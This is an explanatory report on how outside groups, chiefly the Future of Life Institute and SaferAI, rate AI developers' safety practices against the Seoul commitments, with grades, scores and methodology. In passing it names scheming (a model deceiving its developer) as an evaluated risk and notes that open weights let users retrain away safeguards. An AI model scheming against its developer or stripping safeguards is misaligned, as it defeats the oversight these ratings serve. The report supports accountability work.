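# Which AI developers external safety ratings cover, and which they leave out

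## The Seoul safety commitments and who checks them

Several nonprofits, university groups and public bodies assess how AI developers manage the risks of their most capable models. Some publish grades or percentages, while others only record whether a company has kept its promises. No two cover quite the same companies. Many of the promises come from the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies agreed to in May 2024 at a summit in Seoul hosted by the British and South Korean governments. The commitments concern the severe harm that "frontier AI" might do, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. Frontier AI here means general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced existing ones.

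### What the companies promised

Each company's central promise was to publish a safety framework, a written policy on severe risks, by the next summit, which took place in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. The full text, available in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has eight numbered paragraphs on what the companies would do. They would assess the risks of a frontier model before releasing it and, as appropriate, during training. They would set thresholds, levels of risk they would treat as intolerable unless they could reduce them, and give examples of situations that would cross them. They would write out in advance what they would do if a model reached a threshold. If no safeguard could bring the risk back below the threshold, they would not develop or deploy the model. They would also be publicly transparent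 about how they were carrying out these commitments.

The commitments leave much of the judgement to the company. It sets its own risk thresholds, with advice from "trusted actors", including its home government "as appropriate". It may continue developing a model as long as its own assessment puts the remaining risk below the threshold. It also decides when to withhold information because disclosure would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit. Under the last paragraph, companies promise to explain how outsiders take part, "if at all", in assessing whether they follow their frameworks, so a company could keep that promise by saying that outsiders take no part.

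The text provides for no inspector and no penalty, and a company that misses the deadline keeps its place on the list. In the UK government's press release of 21 May 2024, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, said the commitments would "ensure" transparency and accountability from the leading companies. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Prize-winning AI researcher, welcomed them in the same release but added that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany them. Bengio's view seems to fit the text better.

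At the previous summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, four large developers had agreed to let outsiders test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report that three of the four had yet to give Britain's AI Safety Institute pre-release access by late April 2024. When Computer Weekly asked the British technology ministry whether voluntary promises were enough given that record, the ministry answered that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

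### Who signed, and who did not

The UK government named the 16 original signatories in its press release. Its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) page records further additions on 7 February 2025. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, identified the new signatories as NVIDIA, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI. They joined three days before the Paris summit opened, so they had almost no time to meet the original deadline.

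| Region | Signed in May 2024 | Joined by February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| North America | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, NVIDIA |
| Europe | Mistral AI | none |
| Middle East | G42, Technology Innovation Institute | none |
| Asia | Naver, Samsung Electronics, Zhipu AI | 01.AI, MiniMax |

Some of the 20 are much less familiar than Google or OpenAI. Mistral is French, Cohere is Canadian, Naver is South Korean, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute are both from the United Arab Emirates. Magic, a Californian company, works on automating research and programming. Zhipu AI, listed as Zhipu.ai in the Seoul commitments and as Z.ai in recent ratings, was the only Chinese company among the original 16. MiniMax and 01.AI joined later, bringing the Chinese total to three.

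Two of the best-known Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Alibaba, are missing from the table. Neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, has signed the commitments. Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI noted this in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), and both companies are still listed as "Not Signed" in the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a set of grades from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute. Alibaba has invested in two signatories, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, as MLex reported, but that does not make it a signatory itself.

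A poor grade for DeepSeek or Alibaba is therefore a judgement on their practices and does not show that they broke a Seoul promise. But a company can lose marks for never having made the promise, because the Future of Life Institute counts Seoul status among the ten indicators in its information-sharing category, and its reviewers may weigh that indicator as they like. Mistral and Zhipu AI did sign, but the institute had found no published framework from either by 3 June 2026, when it stopped collecting evidence, nearly 16 months after the deadline.

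DeepSeek has made some public promises about AI. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment, put it among the Chinese companies whose promises had come to resemble those of their Western rivals. Any accusation that DeepSeek broke its word would have to start from the promises it made.

### What a safety framework contains

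METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea of a safety framework in 2023, and Anthropic published the first version of its own that September. Companies use different names for their frameworks. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework, and Amazon a Frontier Model Safety Framework. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), 12 of the 20 signatories had published one by December 2025.

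Most frameworks use conditional rules. The company picks a dangerous capability, defines the level at which it becomes serious, tests its models for it, and commits to particular safeguards for any model that reaches that level. Anthropic, for example, set one threshold at the point where a model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Most safeguards either protect the model's weights, the numerical parameters needed to run it, from theft or stop users from getting dangerous help from the model once it is on sale. A framework may also include conditions for halting if the safeguards are inadequate.

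Not every published framework contains all of these elements. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight, although every signatory had promised in Seoul not to develop or deploy a model in the extreme case. Only nine frameworks included capability thresholds. The other three may not breach the commitments, since the Seoul text allows companies to define thresholds in other ways, such as by estimates of risk.

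Companies also revise their frameworks. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, from 1.0 in September 2023 to 3.4. The Seoul commitments allow revisions as long as the company explains them publicly. Stelling and colleagues point out that when a company gives no reasons for its changes and keeps no log of them, outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible adaptation from a weaker promise.

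### Publication, content and conduct

For a hypothetical signatory, Norvane, the easiest thing to check is whether it has published a safety framework, since anyone can look on the company's website.

Suppose Norvane has published a safety framework in which it commits not to release a model that could guide a biology undergraduate through making a dangerous pathogen. A careful reader will want to know which test Norvane will run, what result would rule out a release, and who in the company can stop a launch. These questions concern the content of the framework, so a reader with expertise and some patience can answer them without Norvane's cooperation.

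Suppose Norvane's testers get a result above the risk threshold three weeks before a launch. Whether the company holds the model back is a matter of conduct. Outsiders might never learn of the result unless Norvane disclosed it, an employee came forward, or an outside body had the right to see the test records.

A good answer to one of these questions is little evidence of a good answer to the next. Norvane might have an admirable framework and ignore it, or a thin framework and very careful staff. Stelling and colleagues, who score the content of frameworks, concede that their method would overrate Norvane in the first case and underrate it in the second, and that outsiders cannot tell the two cases apart without independent audits. The Future of Life Institute uses broader evidence but has much the same difficulty, because it cannot verify what companies report about themselves and has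 to assume that official reports are true.

Outsiders can sometimes see whether a company has kept its commitments. xAI committed in its framework to share its evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. Stelling and colleagues could catch this because the promised publication was missing. If a company broke a promise to withhold a dangerous model or keep its weights secure, no missing document would reveal it.

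### Why outsiders do the rating

The signatories agreed to share with trusted actors, including their home governments, details they could not make public. The text does not oblige governments to publish what they learn. When the UK government announced the commitments, Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, said he expected them to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough. That required someone to collect, read and compare the frameworks. Neither host government took on this work in the agreement, so it was left to whoever was willing to do it.

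Stelling and colleagues think the work is worthwhile for several reasons. A company has a harder time calling a safeguard impractical when a competitor has already committed to it. A public score may also affect whom a company can hire and how regulators treat it. Investors and businesses that build on a company's models can use the scores to judge their own risks. However, Stelling and colleagues warn that a company may write strong promises mainly to improve its score.

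The assessments now in existence differ in what they examine:

- Expert panels grade companies on a wide range of evidence, as seven reviewers do for the Future of Life Institute.
- Analysts score the wording of safety frameworks against fixed criteria, of which SaferAI uses 65.
- Trackers record who has done a promised thing, as in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list of published frameworks, or the Seoul Commitment Tracker, whose results appear in ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations agency for digital technologies.
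- Transparency indices, such as Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index, measure how much developers disclose about their models.
- Academics have scored companies on an older set of voluntary promises, which the White House obtained in 2023.
- Testers run the models themselves, and need no help from the developer if a model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its parameters.
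- Some developers must now also produce safety documents by law, in the European Union and several American states, which gives outsiders material to check but is not itself a rating.

### Low scores, zeros and missing scores

The makers of each rating have a rule for choosing which companies to assess. The Future of Life Institute mainly selects developers of the most capable models and includes at least one from each of North America, Europe and Asia. Stelling and colleagues assessed the companies that had published a framework as promised in Seoul.

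The same failing can therefore look quite different from one rating to another. Mistral has published no safety framework. This contributed to an F for safety frameworks in the Future of Life Institute's index, but Mistral has no score in SaferAI's 2025 results. Cohere has the lowest score in SaferAI's table, 8%, but that doesn't make it the worst of the signatories. Unlike Mistral, Cohere has published a framework that anyone can read, so people can see what is missing and challenge SaferAI's assessment.

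A score of zero needs more caution, because the Future of Life Institute gave zero points wherever it had no information in its analysis of whistleblowing policies (the rules that protect employees who report wrongdoing). DeepSeek and Zhipu AI both averaged 0.0, and Zhipu AI had skipped that part of the institute's questionnaire. Mistral averaged 0.5 out of 10, although it says it has a formal whistleblower policy, which it has not made public. A zero of this kind means that the institute looked and found nothing, which is good evidence of poor transparency but rather weak evidence about the company's internal practices. The institute acknowledges that it struggles to tell poor transparency from poor practice.

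A company may lack a score because the raters never looked at it. Inflection AI signed the Seoul commitments but is not among the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index or the twelve in SaferAI's 2025 paper. It is missing from both because of their selection rules, so its absence is not evidence that it works carefully or carelessly.

These choices also affect the industry averages people quote. The median score across SaferAI's twelve companies is 18%. Stelling and colleagues name six other signatories that published no framework, and scoring each of them as zero would lower the median to 13.5%.

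## Expert grades: the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades AI companies from A to F. A panel of academics and policy specialists decides the grades, which the institute publishes roughly twice a year. Besides a company's safety framework, the panel considers how it tests its models, how those models do on public safety tests, what protection whistleblowers have and how the company lobbies. In the fourth edition, from July 2026, Anthropic got the best overall grade, a C+. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed, with Mistral in last place.

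### Which companies the institute grades

The first edition came out in late 2024 and covered six companies: Anthropic, Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory), Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI. The institute has dropped none of them and has added DeepSeek in July 2025, Alibaba's cloud division in December 2025 and Mistral in July 2026, for a total of nine. Mistral had signed the Seoul commitments more than two years before it was added.

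The institute mainly selects companies that have released the most capable models available, or that did so earlier and are still investing in new ones. Companies' promises have little to do with the selection. For the 2026 edition, the institute judged capability by the 11 April 2026 standings on the Arena leaderboard, which ranks models by the votes of users who compare their answers. It also considered whether each company was still investing in frontier models, and made sure to include at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia.

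DeepSeek would not have qualified on its leaderboard ranking alone, because it had no model in the top ten on the cut-off date. The institute kept it for "one additional iteration" because of its sustained investment in research. The panel graded V4, which DeepSeek released after the cut-off. If DeepSeek's models don't rank higher, the next edition could omit the company, which received an F in this one.

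The institute does not explain which selection criterion Mistral met, but it may have included Mistral for its location. Mistral is the only European company on the list if Google DeepMind, which is based in London, is counted as American like its parent. Mistral came last in a group that the institute picked mostly for technical strength, so we can't tell from its rank whether it is worse than the many developers outside that group.

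Seven of the nine companies, all but Alibaba and DeepSeek, are Seoul signatories. No company has ever left the list, so the index has never graded the other 13 signatories: Amazon, Cohere, G42, IBM, Inflection AI, Magic, Microsoft, MiniMax, Naver, NVIDIA, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and 01.AI.

Amazon and Microsoft are the most surprising absences, given their size and how many businesses use AI through their cloud services. Presumably their own models rank too low to be included. The institute plans to cover more regions and companies as the frontier changes, but has not set a date.

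The rule is reasonable because severe harm is most likely to come first from the most capable models, and the reviewers can only read so much. The 2026 report runs to about 120 pages for nine companies, so adding 13 more would more than double the work. But the rule makes the index a poor way to check which companies kept their Seoul promises, because a signatory can go ungraded if its model is mediocre.

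### How the panel arrives at a grade

The institute's staff collect evidence on 37 indicators, which they sort into six domains:

- Risk assessment is about how a company tests a model for dangerous capabilities, and whether outsiders take part.
- Current harms takes in scores on safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), privacy, serious incidents and military work.
- Safety frameworks is about the content of a company's published policy. Here the institute borrows SaferAI's criteria but leaves the scoring to its own panel.
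- Existential safety asks how a company plans to keep control of future systems that match or exceed human abilities.
- Governance and accountability covers a company's legal structure and its treatment of whistleblowers.
- Information sharing ranges from system prompts, the standing instructions that a company gives its model, to positions on new laws.

Thirty-five of the indicators carry over from the December 2025 edition. The two new ones, on serious incidents and military use, are both in the current harms category.

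Most of the evidence is public. The institute's staff read model cards, research papers, company policies and press reports, and take benchmark scores from the organisations that run the tests. On 20 April 2026 they also emailed the companies a survey of 35 questions, 16 of them about whistleblowing. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Zhipu AI replied, while Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June and sent it to the seven reviewers the same day.

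The reviewers include Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Yi Zeng, the founding dean of an AI safety institute in Beijing. They grade only the domains that suit their expertise. Each domain has a written scale of absolute standards, so all nine companies could pass or all could fail. In risk assessment, for example, an A requires comprehensive tests with independent review, and an F means there is no credible assessment and serious harm is uncontrolled.

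The indicators within a domain have no fixed weights, so one reviewer might grade current harms mainly on benchmark scores and another mainly on lawsuits over deaths. The institute wants reviewers to be free to emphasize what they think is critical, but it admits that this freedom is in tension with consistency between reviewers.

The institute converts each letter grade to a number on the American grade-point scale, from 4.3 for an A+ down to 0 for an F. It averages the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averages the six domains to get an overall score. Each domain counts for a sixth of that score, so the ten indicators on information sharing together carry the same weight as the four on existential safety.

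The institute publishes a letter grade for each domain but not the average behind it, and it keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential. An outsider can't tell whether a D came from reviewers who all gave a D or from one who gave a B and others who gave an F.

### The grades of Zhipu AI, DeepSeek and Mistral

| Edition | Companies graded | Zhipu AI | DeepSeek | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
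| Late 2024 | 6 | D | not graded | not graded |
| July 2025 | 7 | F | F | not graded |
| December 2025 | 8 | D | D | not graded |
| July 2026 | 9 | D- | F | F |

Only Zhipu AI has a grade from every edition, and that grade has never been higher than a D. In the December 2025 edition, Zhipu AI scored 1.12 and DeepSeek 1.02. In the July 2026 edition, Zhipu AI ranked fifth with 0.88, DeepSeek eighth with 0.47, and Mistral, in its first appearance, ninth with 0.33.

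DeepSeek's score more than halved in seven months, but this is weak evidence that its safety practices got worse. Seven of the eight companies scored in both editions did worse in the second, and only Meta improved. Between editions, two reviewers left the panel and one joined, the institute added two indicators, and the companies released new models. Since each reviewer decides how much each indicator matters, a stricter panel could lower a company's score even if the company changed nothing.

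Evidence supports some of the drops in grades. Zhipu AI fell from a D+ to an F in risk assessment. In December, the institute had credited it with letting outside evaluators publish their safety results without censorship. In its next survey reply, Zhipu AI said it had not commissioned any outside testing before releasing its latest model, which may well explain part of the drop.

The July 2026 grades by domain were as follows.

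| Domain | Indicators | Zhipu AI | DeepSeek | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | F | F | F |
| Current harms | 9 | C- | D- | F |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | D- | F | F |
| Existential safety | 4 | F | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | F | F | F |
| Information sharing | 10 | D | D- | D- |
| Overall score | 37 | 0.88 | 0.47 | 0.33 |

The institute averages the reviewers' grades before turning them into letters, and it seems to round down when it does so. xAI's overall score of 0.65, for instance, became an F because it fell just short of the 0.7 needed for a D-. An F can therefore stand for any average from 0 to just under 0.7. This is why the institute gives Mistral 0.33, even though its five Fs, worth 0 each, and one D-, worth 0.7, average only about 0.12.

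At least one reviewer must have given Mistral better than an F in a domain where its final grade was F. Its overall score is 0.33, so its six domain averages must add up to about 2. Its D- in information sharing accounts for less than 1 of that, so the other five domains must account for roughly another 1.

The same calculation from the published letters gives DeepSeek 0.23 and Zhipu AI 0.57, again well below their real scores. All nine companies' real scores are higher than those calculated from their letters, which would be expected if the institute rounds down.

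The overall score is a better guide than the letter grades, but small gaps between companies mean little. If five reviewers graded a domain and one of them had given Mistral a C instead of an F, Mistral's overall score would have risen by about 0.07, half the distance to DeepSeek's. Zhipu AI finished only 0.01 ahead of Alibaba.

The F in existential safety does little to distinguish these three companies from the others. Alibaba, Meta and xAI also got an F, and even Anthropic and OpenAI got only a D+. The reviewers found that no company had a credible plan for controlling much more powerful systems.

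### What the low grades consist of

DeepSeek, Mistral and Zhipu AI have published no safety frameworks, so in that domain the reviewers could credit them only for related steps, such as signing general commitments, which one reviewer called "generic and used only as a reference". The institute's grading sheet lists the Seoul commitments for Mistral, and a 2024 Chinese set for DeepSeek and Zhipu AI, published by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute. Signatories to the Chinese commitments agreed, among other things, to define realistic baselines for risk and to assess how people might abuse AI in frontier fields.

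Zhipu AI has no safety framework, but it got a D- for safety frameworks rather than an F because it has a dedicated safety team. xAI, which has published a framework, got only a D. The two grades are therefore not both assessments of a published document.

The sheet lists almost no risk assessment for any of the three. For DeepSeek's V4 and Mistral's Large 3, the institute found no mention of tests for cyberattacks, automated AI research, manipulation, scheming (deceiving the developer in pursuit of other goals) or help with biological or chemical weapons.

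Zhipu AI disclosed slightly more. It said it had released the same version of GLM-5 that went through the final round of safety tests, but gave no details of those tests. Its technical report includes a score of 43.2% on CyberGym, a benchmark on finding vulnerabilities in real software. The institute did not count this as risk assessment because Zhipu AI reported the score without discussing risk.

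The whole industry shares some of these gaps. The institute found no company, including Anthropic, that had commissioned an independent review of its own tests for dangerous capabilities. But Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI described their tests at length and let outsiders run other tests. They also pay outsiders who report certain weaknesses in their AI systems. The institute found no such public programme at DeepSeek, Mistral or Zhipu AI.

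The benchmark scores come from running the models, so a company can't get a bad score merely by disclosing little. The institute used four sets of results but had none for Meta's latest model, so the last column of this table covers only Alibaba, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI.

| Test | Zhipu AI | DeepSeek | Mistral | Range of the other five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Safety (higher is better) | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.87 to 0.98 |
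| AIR-Bench (higher is better) | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.77 to 0.93 |
| TrustLLM (higher is better) | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.57 to 0.62 |
| Center for AI Safety dashboard (lower is better) | 54.5 | 60.2 | 69.3 | 34.8 to 57.7 |

Mistral came last on all four. Its worst result was on AIR-Bench, which uses 5,694 prompts based on government regulations and company policies to measure how often a model refuses requests it should refuse. Mistral's model scored 0.40, and no other model scored below 0.77. Mistral also did poorly on HarmBench, the part of HELM Safety that tests whether users can get around a model's safeguards. It scored 0.47, compared with 0.68 for DeepSeek and 0.80 for Zhipu AI.

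However, Mistral's overall HELM Safety score is probably too low. One of its five parts is BBQ, a multiple-choice test of social bias that counts only exact matches with the right answer. Mistral got 0.14 on it and Google's Gemini got 0.00. Each question has three options, so random guessing would get about a third right. Scores this far below chance suggest that the models gave their answers in the wrong format.

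Google's published average of 0.87 seems to leave out its zero, since it matches the average of the other four parts. Mistral's average includes its 0.14. Without that score, Mistral's average rises from 0.67 to about 0.81, level with Zhipu AI. Its AIR-Bench score, which is more damaging than its average, doesn't change.

Zhipu AI's results are much better than its overall grade suggests. It scored 0.94 on AIR-Bench, the highest of any company and just ahead of OpenAI. It also did slightly better than Anthropic on MASK, which tests whether a model will lie under pressure. It was weak elsewhere, with the lowest score on XSTest, which checks the balance between being helpful and harmless. Still, its C- for current harms was higher than Meta's and xAI's grades.

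Current harms also includes each company's record of incidents:

- Security researchers found a DeepSeek database that anyone could open, with more than a million records, including users' chats. Within about half an hour of their first message the database was closed to outsiders, but DeepSeek never replied to them.
- A Chinese state cybersecurity centre named Zhipu AI's chatbot among products that collected more personal information than users had authorised.
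- Hackers stole 450 repositories of Mistral's source code and training data. Mistral confirmed a breach but said that its core systems and user data were unaffected.

All three companies also release the full weights of their leading models without any protection against tampering. Someone who downloads one can retrain it to remove its safeguards.

The reviewers had very little material on governance. Only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a whistleblower policy, and Google DeepMind and Meta supplied some details of theirs. On information sharing, the institute found that DeepSeek, Mistral and Zhipu AI disclose neither their system prompts nor a specification of how their models should behave. The reviewers considered Mistral the most dismissive of the nine companies about severe risks.

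DeepSeek and Mistral did not reply to the survey. They lost a chance to fill the gaps in their sheets, and they also did worse on information sharing, because replying is one of its ten indicators. Zhipu AI did reply, and the institute describes it as more transparent than its Chinese peers. The institute's website lists some progress for Zhipu AI, such as its preparations for responding to incidents, but none for DeepSeek or Mistral.

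### Disputes over the grades

Mistral told the news agency AFP that the institute's method does not suit its approach to developing models. If Mistral meant its open-weight models, the objection is partly justified. One indicator measures whether a company prevents others from training away its safeguards, which is very hard once anyone can download the weights. The institute also gives credit for being able to roll back a faulty model quickly, but a developer can't recall copies already on other people's computers.

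But open weights also help a company in the index, because the privacy indicator considers whether users can run a powerful model on their own machines. DeepSeek and Zhipu AI also release their weights, and their models did far better than Mistral's on AIR-Bench. A company that releases weights can still publish a framework, describe its tests or answer a survey, and Mistral had promised a framework in Seoul. Mistral's objection might justify a better grade in one or two domains, but it doesn't address most of the evidence against the company.

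The complaint about Chinese companies is more serious. Binding rules require them to file their algorithms with regulators, assess the security of a service before releasing it, and label AI-generated content. Fines can reach 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover. American companies more often make voluntary promises and publish documents about them. A panel that looks for such documents may undervalue what Chinese companies do to comply with the law.

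The institute accepts that a fair comparison is difficult. As in an earlier edition, its grading sheets include a section on Chinese rules for reviewers to take into account. It also suggests that Chinese companies may make fewer voluntary commitments partly because their regulators have different expectations. This context seems to have had some effect. In December 2025 the institute reported that reviewers had commended several practices that Chinese law requires, and in 2026 all three Chinese companies got credit for marking AI-generated text, which a national standard requires. The institute found no such marking at Anthropic, Meta or xAI.

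The rules can't explain everything, though. According to the institute, no binding national rule in China explicitly addresses the severe risks of frontier AI or sets out how companies should assess them. Shenzhen requires an assessment before certain high-risk uses of AI, but its regulation doesn't apply to Zhipu AI's models, which come from Beijing, or to DeepSeek's, which come from Zhejiang province. A draft standard from Shanghai covers biological weapons, deception and self-replication, but companies don't have to follow a draft. So DeepSeek's blank risk assessment sheet can't be explained by a legal duty that the company was meeting without saying so.

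The panel also criticized companies that leave the hardest problems to the state, describing reliance on government guidance for existential safety as "complete passivity." The institute adds that the ratings of Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI largely reflect Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own leadership, so the three might have done even worse without those rules. The final ranking doesn't follow nationality very closely. Zhipu AI and Alibaba both finished above the American company xAI, while DeepSeek, under the same national laws, scored little more than half as much as either of the other Chinese companies.

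The institute's own position also invites some suspicion, because two of the ten indicators for information sharing reward companies for cooperating with it. One is for answering its survey, and the other is for endorsing a statement it organised in October 2025, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, AI far beyond human abilities. The effect on the overall scores is probably slight, since information sharing counts for only a sixth and reviewers can ignore any indicator they think unimportant. But a company that disagrees with the institute about superintelligence can fairly object to the second indicator.

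The hardest objection to answer is that the panel grades missing evidence much as it would grade bad practice. DeepSeek, Mistral and Zhipu AI all have an F for risk assessment. Zhipu AI stated that it had commissioned no outside tests before release. DeepSeek and Mistral didn't publicly mention any, so they may have done some in private, though that seems unlikely. As with the zeros for whistleblowing policies, silence counts against a company's transparency. But an F here also means that serious harm is uncontrolled, and silence can't establish that.

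The reviewers disagreed about how to treat a lack of information. On governance, some found "not much to evaluate" at DeepSeek, Mistral and Zhipu AI. Others pointed out that there were no reports of these companies retaliating against whistleblowers, whereas Meta lost marks for suppressing dissent despite having a reasonable policy on paper. When a company says little and attracts few investigative reporters, neither the lack of published policies nor the lack of reported scandals is strong evidence of how it behaves.

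The panel still has a good reason to be strict. If it gave silent companies the benefit of the doubt, they would do better than companies that admitted a weakness, and companies would have little reason to answer the survey. In risk assessment, however, strictness did not reward candour, because Zhipu AI, which admitted a weakness, got the same F as DeepSeek and Mistral, which said nothing.

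## Scoring written safety frameworks: SaferAI's ratings

SaferAI, a French nonprofit, scores safety frameworks from 0% to 100%. Its researchers consider the commitments in a company's framework and ignore benchmark results, survey replies and press reports. In the December 2025 results, Anthropic came first of twelve companies with 34% and Cohere last with 8%. Mistral, Zhipu AI and DeepSeek have no score, because SaferAI now assesses only companies that have published a framework.

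### How Mistral lost its score

SaferAI rated Mistral once, in its first ratings in October 2024, which also covered Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. The researchers scored each company from 0 (no risk management) to 5 (strong risk management), using everything relevant it had made public, including research papers and model cards. Chow (2024), in *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds*, reported that Anthropic scored highest with 2.2 and xAI lowest with 0, while Mistral and Meta were both rated "very weak". Chow gave no number for Mistral, but a later TIME article reported that Meta's score was equivalent to 14%, so Mistral's was presumably low too.

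In July 2025, SaferAI published new ratings that no longer covered anything except frameworks. Mistral had no framework, so it was no longer rated. Zhipu AI wasn't among the six companies rated in 2024 and hasn't received a SaferAI score in any of these rounds.

| Company | October 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 44% (2.2 out of 5) | 35% | 34% |
| OpenAI | "weak" | 33% | 33% |
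| Google DeepMind | "weak" | 20% | 20% |
| Meta | 14% | 22% | 21% |
| xAI | 0% | 18% | 16% |
| Mistral | "very weak" | not scored | not scored |

Stelling and colleagues, who produced the December results, give three reasons for reading only frameworks. First, a framework is a formal commitment to keep doing something, while a research paper or model card may describe something the company did only once. For example, Anthropic wrote in 2022 about open-ended red-teaming, in which testers probe a model for dangers that nobody has listed in advance. If its current framework doesn't mention the practice, an outsider can't tell whether Anthropic still does it. Second, the researchers wanted to be fair to smaller companies, which publish less and so have fewer chances to earn credit. Third, model cards vary so much in detail, even within one company, that the researchers found it hard to score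 them consistently.

These are good reasons for choosing one kind of document, but they don't explain why the results table leaves out a company that promised the document and never produced it. SaferAI could have given Mistral a row marked "no framework". Instead, Stelling and colleagues list six signatories in a footnote as having published nothing despite their promise: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI.

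The rule has an advantage over the Future of Life Institute's because it admits companies whose models are far from the top of a leaderboard. Seven of SaferAI's twelve companies, including Amazon and Microsoft, have never received a grade from the institute. Stelling and colleagues wanted smaller developers in the sample partly because one of them might have written a good commitment that larger ones could copy.

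SaferAI's later rule is weaker on open-weight models because it leaves out three developers that release them, Mistral, Zhipu AI and DeepSeek. *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* described SaferAI's first method, and the ratings at that time did include Mistral. Even so, a reader commented there that rating the leading companies assumed nobody else mattered, when open-source developers were a growing source of risk.

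Comparing the first column of the table with the other two is risky because SaferAI changed its method after 2024. It read fewer documents, used a more detailed method, and began to score how companies govern themselves. Some of the score changes do reflect what companies did. TIME reported that Anthropic lost marks partly because it had dropped commitments on insider threats days before releasing its Claude 4 models, which SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, called "very bad process". The two 2025 columns are easier to compare because SaferAI scored frameworks against 65 criteria in both.

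### What the researchers look for

The 65 criteria come from an earlier paper by Campos and colleagues, who adapted practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Stelling and colleagues sort them into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the overall score:

- Risk identification covers known dangers, the search for unknown ones, and risk modelling, which means working out step by step how a model could lead to harm.
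- Risk analysis and evaluation is about how much risk the company will accept and which measurements would show that it had reached that limit.
- Risk treatment covers security for the model's weights, safeguards against misuse, evidence that a model won't act against its developer's wishes, and monitoring after release.
- Risk governance asks who makes the decisions, who can challenge them, and what the company tells outsiders.

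The second dimension depends on a risk tolerance, which is the maximum risk a company will accept, stated as the probability and severity of a harm. *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* uses an example to show why SaferAI wants companies to state one. Two people disagree about whether a company's safeguards are good enough for a powerful model. One points to an attack that could kill more than a million people, and the other puts the chance of it at about 5%. A 5% chance of a million deaths is an expected 50,000 deaths, and further testing of the model cannot settle whether that is acceptable. SaferAI holds that any company that sets a capability threshold has already decided how much risk to accept, even if it never writes the number down.

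A company then has to turn its risk tolerance into pairs of measurements. Norvane, the hypothetical signatory, might decide that if its model helps novices through more than a certain share of the steps in making a pathogen, its filters must block at least a certain share of attempts to get that help. The first figure is a key risk indicator and the second is a key control indicator. Norvane should also explain why blocking that share of attempts keeps the remaining risk within its tolerance, and commit to pausing if its filters can't do so.

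SaferAI scores a framework on each criterion at 0%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100%. A score of 0% means the framework doesn't mention the matter, 25% means it covers the matter partially and in little detail, and 100% means the coverage could hardly be better. Firm commitments ("we will") score higher than tentative ones ("we may consider"). For some criteria, a company can also earn full marks by having outsiders do the work, for example by commissioning a rigorous evaluation instead of running one itself.

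One researcher gave initial scores on three of the dimensions and another on governance. Two more then checked all the scores for consistency. Rating twelve companies on 65 criteria produced 780 scores, and the researchers published each one with the passage it rests on, their reasoning and a suggestion for improvement. This makes SaferAI's results much easier to challenge than the Future of Life Institute's, because the institute keeps its reviewers' individual grades confidential.

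### The twelve scores

The December 2025 results were as follows.

| Company | Overall | Governance | Treatment | Analysis | Identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% |
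| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% |

The scores are low partly because of the standard, which Stelling and colleagues call aspirational because it comes from industries that have had decades to learn from accidents. So Anthropic's 34% doesn't mean that it does a third of what a reasonable AI company could do today.

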